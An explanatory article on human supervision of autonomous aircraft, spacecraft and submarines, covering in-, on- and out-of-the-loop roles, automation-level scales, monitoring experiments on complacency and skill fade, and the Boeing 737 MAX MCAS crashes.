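# Human supervision and its removal in autonomous aircraft, spacecraft and submarines, and how standards should define the human role

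## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

Human supervision of an autonomous aircraft, spacecraft or submarine means that the vehicle controls itself while a person watches and stands ready to step in. In aviation, the practice dates back to the Sperry autopilot of 1912, which held an aircraft steady at a Paris safety competition two years later while both pilots stood on the wings, according to the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014). By 1947 an autopilot had flown a C-53 transport across the Atlantic, including takeoff and landing. Some vehicles now carry out functions that nobody can interrupt, because radio contact is slow or absent, or because danger arrives faster than a person can react.

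Engineers describe a person's role by its position relative to a loop, the cycle of sensing, interpreting, choosing and acting that any controller repeats, whether a pilot or a computer. A well-known version from Vietnam-era air combat theory calls the steps observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot completes the cycle once when changing heading, while a digital flight control system may complete it 30 times a second.

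A person is *in the loop* when the system does not carry out a given function until that person decides or acts. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person supervises and can intervene in time to change the outcome. People are *out of the loop* when, by design, no one can intervene in the function while it runs, though people still set its limits beforehand and review it afterwards. The supervisor is whoever watches the system, whatever their job title, and an override is the power to stop, reverse or replace one of the system's actions.

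Being on the loop is awkward, as *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) explains using the example of a coffee machine. Someone who sets the timer and goes to bed is out of the loop and sleeps well, but someone who has to supervise the machine all night needs a display of its current state, training in the order of its states and perhaps an alarm before each change, and will probably sleep badly. The supervisor has little to do until something fails, and then has to take over at once.

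Each arrangement also calls for different equipment. Olson and Wuennenberg's *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* applies a scale by the human-factors researcher Charles Billings to an uncrewed aircraft on a collision course. Under management by consent, which puts the operator in the loop, the aircraft does not turn until the operator agrees. The display therefore has to give the operator enough information, early enough, to make a real judgement, which is hard under time pressure. Under management by exception, which puts the operator on the loop, the aircraft turns first and the operator may object afterwards. This removes the approval step but can demand more of the operator, who has to recognise what the aircraft is doing, and why, before correcting it. In autonomous operation, the operator is out of the loop and has no override, and Olson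 and Wuennenberg thought it unclear what the display should show, if anything.

Armed forces draw these lines differently. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). That definition covers weapons with a human on the loop or out of it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised ones, and adds that people often use the competing phrases for human control interchangeably. The official wording may change, because President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump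 calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

### One aircraft, three arrangements

Each label applies to a function, such as choosing a route or avoiding a collision, and a single flight usually involves more than one label. The Global Hawk, a large uncrewed US Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, is an example.

The Global Hawk's operators are in the loop for its route. They enter waypoints, and the aircraft does not take up a new route until they do. They are on the loop for flight control, because computers hold the aircraft steady while the operators watch and can send new instructions. The operators can hardly fly it by hand. Signal delay had already ruled out piloting such aircraft remotely in real time, and the National Research Council recounts that as automation improved, designers left the stick and rudder pedals out of the first Global Hawk ground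 station in 1998. Everyone is out of the loop during the emergency return that follows a lost link, when the communication channel between vehicle and operator fails. The aircraft flies a return that people programmed earlier, and nobody can alter it while the link is down.

A crash in North Dakota on 6 August 2021 falls between two of these arrangements. Marchbank summarises the Air Force investigation in *The unseen hand*. After 14 hours in the air, the ground workstation locked up. The aircraft was programmed to return to base after such a failure, but the remote pilot did not cut the link, and it arrived higher than it should have. It attempted a missed approach (an abandoned landing) and flew into the ground north of the base. Cutting the link would have taken every person out of the loop, and the investigators concluded that the aircraft would then have descended normally to the runway.

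Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop also depends on how finely one divides the functions. An operator may be on the loop for "flight control" as a whole but have no part in any single correction by a system that makes 30 a second. Saying that an aircraft "has a human on the loop" therefore means little without naming the function.

### Removal by design and loss of awareness

Researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe a supervisor who may have full power to intervene but no longer knows what the automation is doing. This is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem or, more plainly, loss of awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) attributes it to trouble with monitoring, vigilance and trust, to poor feedback from the system, and to people being less engaged when they have less to do. Experiments have measured how readily people lose awareness in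 this way.

Barshi gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. The pilots had every control in front of them, but they probably did not recognise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in "heading mode" instead of switching to "navigation mode". Barshi counts this among the likely causes. Ground staff who follow a Global Hawk on radar during a lost-link return are in the opposite position, because they may know exactly what the aircraft is doing but cannot intervene.

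Barshi uses "out of the loop" to mean both having no control and having no feedback. His example of drivers asleep at the wheel of a Tesla shows why it is useful to distinguish the two. The car's design puts the driver on the loop, but a sleeping driver has dropped out of it. Clearer displays, alarms and training can help with that. They don't help with a function that no one can interrupt, where safety depends on the limits people set in advance and how well they tested it. For this reason, the National Research Council committee argued that people become more important as systems become more autonomous.

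### Automation, autonomy and the two classic scales

Automation usually means that a machine carries out a task by rules its designers fixed, while autonomy usually means that it works out for itself how to reach a goal, including in conditions its designers did not specify. The National Research Council committee compared the two trait by trait and found no absolute distinction. Advanced automation rarely handles situations beyond the routine and advanced autonomy usually does, but both react to their surroundings and commonly replace human decisions.

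Calling a system automated or autonomous does not establish whether a person can intervene. An airbag is simply automated, yet nobody can stop it once it fires, while a highly autonomous aircraft may have a supervisor with a full override. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation standards, blurred this distinction in 2011 when it defined an autonomous aircraft as an uncrewed one that "does not allow" the pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. The committee called the definition unfortunate, since operators of uncrewed aircraft can intervene whenever they are in contact, and proposed "does not require" instead, which describes an aircraft that can manage without intervention rather than one that prevents it.

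Olson and Wuennenberg distinguish autonomy, the ability to act without human input, from authority, the ability to give control inputs that the operator cannot override. When a person is in the loop for a given function, the automation has little of either. When a person is on the loop, the automation has autonomy but not final authority, and when everyone is out of the loop, it has both.

The best-known scale of such arrangements comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms and set out ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a task. The table paraphrases the levels as later writers usually cite them. The right-hand column is an addition to the original scale.

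| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop, if the time is long enough |
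| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop, if the person can still change the outcome |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | As level 7, but the person has to think of asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | As level 7, but the person may never hear of it |
| 10 | Acts with no regard to the person | Out of the loop |

The important step is from level 5, where the system does not act if the person says nothing, to level 6, where it does. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), which extended an eight-level NASA scale for uncrewed naval boats, draws the line elsewhere. At its level 4 the person picks a task from the computer's proposals, but if they pick nothing within a set time, the computer goes ahead with its own choice. The paper labels this "in the loop", but by the definitions above it is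 on the loop, because the system can act without a human decision.

A single number also does not show differences within a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can make each stage anything from fully manual to fully automatic. One system may gather and interpret radar data without human help, then leave the decision and the manoeuvre to a pilot. Another may wait for a human decision and then carry it out alone.

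Van Tuijn and colleagues tried something similar with naval experts. Two experts tested interfaces that each kept one level of automation throughout, and had no clear preference among them. Two others then assessed a version that mixed levels, in which the system did most of the observing and interpreting while people approved safety-critical actions. The preferred level varied with the stage of the decision. Four people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the case for judging a system stage by stage. Researchers still dispute how useful scales of automation levels are.

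### The time budget

No level on either scale shows whether the person has enough time, and "on the loop" depends on exactly that. The condition is an inequality:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{manoeuvre}} < T_{\text{hazard}}$$

$T_{\text{hazard}}$ runs from the first detectable sign of the hazard to the moment of harm. Transmission time includes sending the warning to the supervisor and the command back to the vehicle, and is practically zero for a pilot on board. Manoeuvre time is how long the vehicle needs to get clear after receiving the command. Subtracting manoeuvre time from $T_{\text{hazard}}$ gives the time budget, the period between the first sign and the last moment at which an intervention still works. Transmission and everything the person does must fit within this budget.

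In an example with illustrative figures, a remotely supervised drone detects another aircraft 3 kilometres ahead. The two are closing at 100 metres a second, so $T_{\text{hazard}}$ is 30 seconds. The drone needs 8 seconds to get clear, which leaves 22 seconds for a response. The supervisor takes 6 seconds to notice the warning, 8 to understand it and 4 to decide, and the link adds 2. That totals 20 seconds, so the supervisor succeeds with 2 seconds to spare.

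Now suppose that the supervisor is busy with another drone and notices after 12 seconds instead of 6. The total rises to 26 seconds and the intervention comes too late. Or suppose that haze halves the detection distance. The hazard is then 15 seconds away and the budget is 7 seconds, but the supervisor needs 18 to notice, understand and decide. The intervention would still come too late with a perfect link, or with a better-trained supervisor who was twice as quick.

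The effect of a late response depends on the arrangement. If the drone waits for approval, it does not turn and the aircraft may collide. If it turns by itself, the supervisor must catch a wrong turn, and often has only the time left after the error becomes visible. A supervisor who cannot intervene in that time is only nominally on the loop. Loss of awareness lengthens the first two terms of the sum, so a supervisor with a working override can still act too late. Designers who find that the sum exceeds the available time have a reason to automate the function completely, though they then lose the chance for a person to catch errors the system might make.

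### Laws, rules, standards and means of compliance

Four kinds of text can define the human role: laws, rules, industry standards and means of compliance. A legislature passes a law, which typically creates a regulator and sets out its powers and duties. The regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, uses those powers to issue rules, which are also binding and often state a result without prescribing a design. A committee of manufacturers, users and officials writes an industry standard, which is usually far more detailed and is voluntary unless a law, rule or contract requires it. A means of compliance is a method, often an industry standard, that the regulator accepts as proof that an applicant has met a rule. An applicant can usually propose another method but has to persuade the regulator that it works. Olson and Wuennenberg describe how the FAA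 based its technical order for collision-avoidance equipment on a performance standard from RTCA, a forum of industry, government and users. Australia's regulator plans a similar approach for highly automated drones and, as Marchbank notes, plans to publish a set of acceptable industry standards between 2026 and 2031.

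## Experiments on people who monitor automation

A person on the loop has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and still have the skill to fix it. Psychologists have tested these abilities for decades, mostly in simulators. People miss many problems, but how many depends on their other tasks and on how the automation fails.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge described a designer who regards the human operator as slow and unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of hard tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

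Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Someone who once ran a plant by hand but has spent years monitoring it will be slower and clumsier than before. Yet operators usually have to take over when the plant is already behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than usual. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which a person running the plant by hand builds continuously but a person stepping in has to assemble on the spot. The first operators of automated plants had learned by running them manually, and Bainbridge also warned that their successors would not have that experience.

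People monitoring automation cannot attend for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If designers installed the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which least often need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

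She drew on earlier research and ran no experiments for the paper, but her argument implies that people will miss failures of automation they have come to rely on, recover badly after those failures, and lose their skills over time.

### Missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the first of these predictions in two experiments with 40 people. The participants, who were not pilots, used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and balanced fuel between tanks by hand, while an automated system monitored four gauges for faults.

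*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up used with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer drifted away from its normal position. Usually the automation lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drifting pointer and press a key. The experimenters had told participants that the automation was imperfect and that they were responsible for catching the faults it missed.

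For half the participants, the automation performed at a constant level, catching either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven that followed. People with the alternating automation were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant automation kept missing many more. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but never caught up with the other group.

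How well people monitored the automation depended more on whether its reliability stayed constant than on how high that reliability was. People whose automation missed seven faults in every block monitored it no better than people whose automation missed two, even though they had far more evidence that it was unreliable. Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted something like this, theorizing that people stop revising their opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way.

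The result changed when Parasuraman and colleagues took away the joystick and the fuel tanks, leaving people only the gauges to watch. People then caught the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, take this as a sign that complacency concerns where people direct their attention. Vigilance, the ability to keep attending to a scene where little happens, declines with time on the task. Complacency is an uncritical reliance on the machine that leads people to look elsewhere. Eye-tracking studies support this, finding that people look at the raw instruments less often when automation also monitors those instruments.

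An accident on a clear night over Florida in 1972 followed this pattern. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were preoccupied with a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. They could have looked at the altimeter, but they assumed the autopilot was holding their altitude.

The participants in the 1993 experiment were amateurs, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not cure it. The experiment's failure rate is a more serious limitation than its use of amateurs. Even the better automation missed a fault about twelve times an hour, whereas Gouraud and colleagues discuss operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours, a rate no laboratory can reproduce. The available evidence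 suggests that rarity makes monitoring worse, because people detect a smaller share of signals as the signals become less frequent. Parasuraman's team thought that complacency could still limit performance after a total failure of automation that had been 99% reliable or better, but they did not test this.

Reports from real flights are partly consistent with this. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of NASA's database of incidents that aviation staff report voluntarily. A probable failure of vigilance was involved in 77% of the incidents where the analysts suspected over-reliance on automation. That percentage doesn't measure how often pilots over-rely on automation, since the analysts began with cases in which they already suspected it.

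Recent research has concentrated on failures that give no warning, like those behind the green light in the 1993 experiment. Barshi uses Dekker and Woods's phrase "strong, silent, and wrong" for such automation, and asks designers at least to eliminate the silence. Tan et al. study systems whose reliability drops without warning, so that operators have to infer the change from scattered errors while they work. A May 2026 study, *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, uses eye movements to distinguish a supervisor who has disengaged from the task from one whose vigilance is falling. If that distinction holds outside the laboratory, a monitoring system could respond differently to each.

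### Awareness and recovery

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, studied how people perform after they notice a failure. Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored rules, and had different degrees of control over it. When the system failed, participants who had less awareness of the situation took longer to decide on their own. Participants who had kept more control while the system was working lost less awareness.

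Endsley divides awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor can read every number on a display and still lack the other two. Endsley and Kiris considered the shift from active to passive processing the most likely cause of the loss of awareness. A person who watches a computer choose a route can skip the reasoning needed to choose it themselves, such as working out why one road is better than another.

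Four years later, Endsley and Kaber tested which parts of a task cause problems when automated. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people worked on a dynamic control task while the computer took on various combinations of monitoring, generating options, choosing between them and carrying out the choice. Automating the last of these improved performance most in normal operation but worsened recovery when the automation failed. Automating the choice between options reduced workload and raised situation awareness, although it improved performance only slightly.

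The most systematic evidence on this trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments. They ranked each experimental condition by its degree of automation, using the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. A system counted as more automated if it did more within a stage or handled later stages. With more automation, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall, but awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

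In the meta-analysis, the harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. Designers can use this as a guideline by having the machine gather and interpret information and leaving the choice of action to a person. But the finding does not fit well with Endsley and Kaber, whose participants were more aware when the computer did the choosing. Onnasch and colleagues also summarised the effects by their statistical significance, which shows the direction of an effect more clearly than its size, so a designer cannot use the meta-analysis to predict how many seconds a given step in automation will add to recovery time.

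Professional pilots show a related effect on tasks that remain manual. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, Hancock (2014) had twelve of them track, monitor and attack targets in a simulator. He automated only the targeting. Under full automation, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon, while partial automation left some of those steps to the pilot. The pilots responded faster on the separate monitoring task when the automation was partial. This result counts against the idea that automation simply frees up a fixed supply of attention, since full automation should then have helped more. With only twelve pilots, the evidence is suggestive at best, but it indicates that automating one task may reduce pilots' engagement with the rest of their work in the cockpit.

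In the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineering professor Mary Cummings described a small experiment that compared flying an uncrewed Army aircraft manually with supervising a computer that flew it. Supervising worked better in normal conditions. In a simulated accident it slowed people down, but they did no worse than people with manual control. Many studies of failure compare one kind of automation with another instead of with manual control, and a supervisor who recovers badly may still do no worse than a tired person who has been flying by hand for hours.

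Short spells of automation also seem fairly harmless. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues put people through four cycles of ten minutes of manual work, ten of automation and ten more of manual work. When people returned to manual control, they did about as well as before, and about as well as a group that had never had the automation. This supports Bainbridge's suggested remedy of giving operators a period of hands-on control in every shift. But the participants reported noticing only between a quarter and a half of the small irregularities built into the automation. The researchers also left open what effect longer spells would have.

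Endsley is pessimistic over longer periods. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), she describes an "automation conundrum": the more capable and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what it is doing, and the less likely they are to be able to take over. Better engineering means that people have to act less often, but it makes each intervention harder. Whether the system becomes safer overall depends on which effect is larger, which will vary by function.

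### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge assumed that manual skill decays when automation does the work. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and abnormal situations with different amounts of automation switched off, and reported how often they normally flew by hand.

Pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. Their cognitive skills had declined more. They struggled to decide which navigational step came next, to recognise failed instruments, and to keep track of their position after losing the moving map. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

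A separate study by Casner and Schooler, described by Gouraud and colleagues, suggests why. Pilots flew approaches in a simulator and answered questions at set moments about what they were thinking. When the level of automation was higher and they had nothing to do, they thought about things unrelated to the flight instead of planning ahead. This is not unique to pilots, since people's minds wander between 24% and 60% of the time, depending on the study. But the usual case for cockpit automation is that it frees the crew to think about the larger picture, and these pilots did not use their spare time that way.

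An airline that only asks its pilots to fly more approaches by hand is therefore training the skill that has faded least. Pilots also need to practise navigating without the map and diagnosing faults without being told which instrument is wrong. Casner's pilots had already learned to fly manually, but Bainbridge's next generation may include remote supervisors who have never flown the aircraft that way and so have no manual skill to refresh.

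### What crews save and accident records miss

Four NASA researchers and a retired certification specialist dispute the premise that people make bad monitors. The experiments seem to support that premise, which can be used to argue that designers should remove people from the role. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues go back to the Fitts report of 1951, a study of air traffic control for the US National Research Council that engineers still cite for its comparison of what people and machines each do best. They read Fitts and his co-authors as calling people poor *passive* monitors, which is a narrower claim than that they are poor monitors in general.

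If people miss failures because human attention has a fixed limit, a designer has little option but to take the job away from them, but if the job is badly arranged, the designer can rearrange it. The 1993 experiment offers some support for the second explanation, since similar participants missed failures when they had competing tasks and caught them efficiently when they didn't. The support is limited because those failures came every few minutes. A supervisor who might see one failure in a career has a much more passive job, and someone who watches several drones also has competing tasks.

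Neogi and colleagues also cite "major incidents" in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those malfunctions the crew had no checklist or other defined procedure to follow. The figures come from a 2013 report on the use of flight path management systems, written by a working group of the FAA's rulemaking committee on performance-based operations and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of industry and government.

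Both percentages describe a set of incidents that ended well because the crew intervened. They do not mean that pilots handle 55% of all malfunctions, or that 45% of all malfunctions have no checklist. If the 45% refers to the malfunction cases, as the wording suggests, crews improvised a response to failed equipment in about a quarter of the set (0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25). The percentages also do not show how many incidents there were. A set of 20 incidents with 11 malfunctions, five of which had no procedure, would produce both figures. Because the set contains only successes, it cannot show how often crews faced the same kind of emergency and failed.

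The figures show that crews sometimes rescue an aircraft from a situation for which nobody had written instructions. A computer can follow a checklist, probably faster than a pilot, but programming it to handle a fault that its designers did not foresee is much harder.

Accident records contain almost nothing about such rescues. Investigators examine crashes in detail and can list the crew's mistakes, but when a pilot catches a fault early and the flight lands, the only record is often a maintenance entry or a voluntary report. Neogi and colleagues note that there is little data on how people succeed, and that systematic study of their successes is only beginning.

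The gap undermines a common argument: human error contributes to most accidents, so removing the human would prevent most accidents. Suppose that over some number of flights crews cause $e$ accidents. Suppose also that $m$ emergencies would end in an accident unless a person intervened, and that crews save a share $s$ of them. Then:

$$\text{accidents with a crew} = e + m(1-s)$$

$$\text{accidents without a crew} = m$$

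Removing the crew reduces accidents only if crews cause more accidents than they prevent ($e > sm$). Accident records include the accidents that crews cause, $e$, and those they fail to prevent, $m(1-s)$, but not those they prevent, $sm$.

In an example with invented numbers, crews cause 7 accidents and fail to prevent 3 others, so an analyst attributes 70% of the accidents to human error. The ten accident reports would be the same whether crews had also prevented 2 accidents or 40. If they had prevented 2, then $m$ is 5, and removing the crews would halve the total. If they had prevented 40, then $m$ is 43, and removing them would more than quadruple it.

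This calculation assumes that the aircraft would stay the same without a crew, but designers would change it. An aircraft built to fly without a crew would handle some of the emergencies that now need a pilot, but it would also introduce new faults. Rescues are also harder to count than crashes, because someone has to judge whether the aircraft would have crashed without the intervention, and pilots may overrate their part. The missing data therefore do not prove that crews make flying safer on balance, but accident statistics alone cannot show the opposite, because they leave out the accidents that crews prevented.

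The rescues and the laboratory failures are compatible. A crew is more likely to notice an engine that fails with a bang than a pointer that drifts under a green light. Most of what is known about rescues also comes from qualified pilots on board the aircraft, usually with a colleague beside them, and a lone supervisor on the ground has neither advantage. Neogi and colleagues accept that people will remain the main defence against unforeseen hazards for some time. But they doubt that a safety assessment is justified in relying on a pilot to notice and correct a failure, known as taking credit for human action, when the pilot lacks the time to respond, has lost awareness of the situation or no longer has the skill. For example, they find it unclear what, if anything, a pilot could do if the flight control computer of an eight-rotor aircraft suffered a catastrophic fault.

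## The Boeing 737 MAX and the reaction expected of its pilots

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots to notice an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it within seconds. On that basis, Boeing let a single sensor trigger the movement. Crews lost control on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and all 346 people on board died.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) caused the movement. Pilots were on the loop for MCAS, but Boeing had left it out of their manuals, so the first crews who had to override it did not know it existed.

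### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in Boeing's tests the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. Certification rules do not allow the controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, so Boeing added MCAS to push the nose back down. Boeing also needed the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian inquiry into the first crash.

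MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Its angle, called the trim, determines how hard a pilot has to pull or push to hold the nose steady. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down. When the reading fell, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its earlier position.

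The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, and it read only the sensor on its own side. One faulty sensor could therefore set off MCAS in normal flight.

Pilots could stop the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. Using the switches also reset MCAS, which trimmed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. Boeing assumed that pilots would undo the whole movement each time. If they undid only part of it, the next activation began with the aircraft already trimmed nose-down.

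In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed. The stabiliser can travel at most 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could use up the full range. KNKT gives the rate of movement as 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so a full activation takes about nine seconds.

On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally cuts off any electric trim that is pushing the nose down. MCAS had to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

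Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and out of the training on differences between the models, and the FAA accepted this. Boeing reasoned that MCAS ran in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal operation and that existing procedures covered any malfunction. It could also cite a US rule against including information in the manual about things the crew cannot control. KNKT objected that Boeing and the FAA had not considered a failure like the one that followed in their discussions, and that pilots who knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of diagnosing it.

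### How pilots enter the safety calculation

Under US rule 25.1309, the worse the effects of a failure on a large aircraft, the less likely the failure must be. A *major* failure significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. A *hazardous* failure overloads the crew so much that they cannot be relied on to perform their tasks accurately or completely, and its limit is once in 10 million hours. A *catastrophic* failure prevents continued safe flight and landing, and its limit is once in a billion hours.

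A fault's category depends on what the crew is likely to do. The same fault may be major if pilots correct it and catastrophic if they don't. The rule therefore requires warnings of unsafe conditions, and it requires analysts to consider the cues that warn the crew and the action the crew has to take. But the probability calculation leaves out human error, as KNKT points out. Once analysts accept that pilots will respond correctly, they estimate only how often the equipment will fail and assume that pilots will always correct it.

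Neogi and colleagues explain that under a companion rule, 25.1302, the equipment crews use must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and let them intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, designers must also let skilled crews manage the mistakes people can be expected to make with it. It is hard to call a function predictable if pilots have never heard of it, even if they have a switch that stops it.

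Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that decision in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) and listed four assumptions about pilots. They would readily recognise the unintended movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure. Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately trim away the extra force on the column. And they would follow memorised emergency procedures, including the one for a runaway stabiliser, in which the crew disconnects the electric trim with two cutout switches.

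KNKT adds that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming a response within three seconds. The FAA's guidance on testing autopilot failures instead treats three seconds as a delay that the aircraft has to tolerate. A pilot testing a failure in the climb or cruise waits at least that long after recognising it before starting to recover. A designer can learn little from this delay about how quickly an airline crew will work out what is wrong.

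The major rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, though Boeing could have added a second. Only a hazardous or catastrophic rating would have required Boeing to trace the effects of individual component failures and build a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could cause the event. KNKT thought that tracing those effects could have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

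Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not get the false warnings it would also cause.

Accounts differ on whether the tests included the larger movement. Boeing told investigators that pilots had tried the full low-speed movement of 2.5 degrees in the simulator and rated it minor, less serious than the smaller movement at high speed. KNKT concluded that the simulator tests never reached 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to trim out each movement.

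### Three flights with a faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop in Florida had calibrated it wrongly. On the flight to Jakarta that night, the captain's control column began to shake at takeoff, falsely warning that the aircraft was about to stall. The shaking continued until landing, about 96 minutes later.

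The captain compared the instruments, concluded that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain then recognised that the trim was moving by itself and used the cutout switches. This took the crew 3 minutes and 40 seconds, during which MCAS activated 12 times. The captain's reports after landing mentioned neither the shaking column nor the switches.

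Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. The column shook again, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. When the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, well within the time Boeing had assumed, but he did not use the electric trim until the ten seconds were over. The next time MCAS activated, he used the electric trim after eight seconds.

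The false readings led the crew to a different procedure. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer needed more than a minute to find it. He was still working through it and answering air traffic control while MCAS activated repeatedly. For more than five minutes, the captain kept control by trimming up after each activation. He then handed over to the first officer, who trimmed up for shorter periods, in one case for one second after an eight-second activation. Within about a minute, the stabiliser was close to its nose-down limit and the first officer was pulling with a force of 103 pounds, although the rules allow only 75, even for a short two-handed pull. The crash killed all 189 people on board.

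After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off (FAA, 2021). The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore took off four months later with instructions that neither Lion Air crew had. According to the NTSB, citing the preliminary investigation report, the left sensor's reading jumped to almost 60 degrees above the right one, the control column shook, and after the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain corrected part of the movement. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

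But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down when the crew cut the electric trim, so they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. The recorded data suggest that the electric trim was on again about 32 seconds before impact, when the crew made two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board. The crew knew the procedure, but its result also depended on how far the stabiliser had moved when they carried it out.

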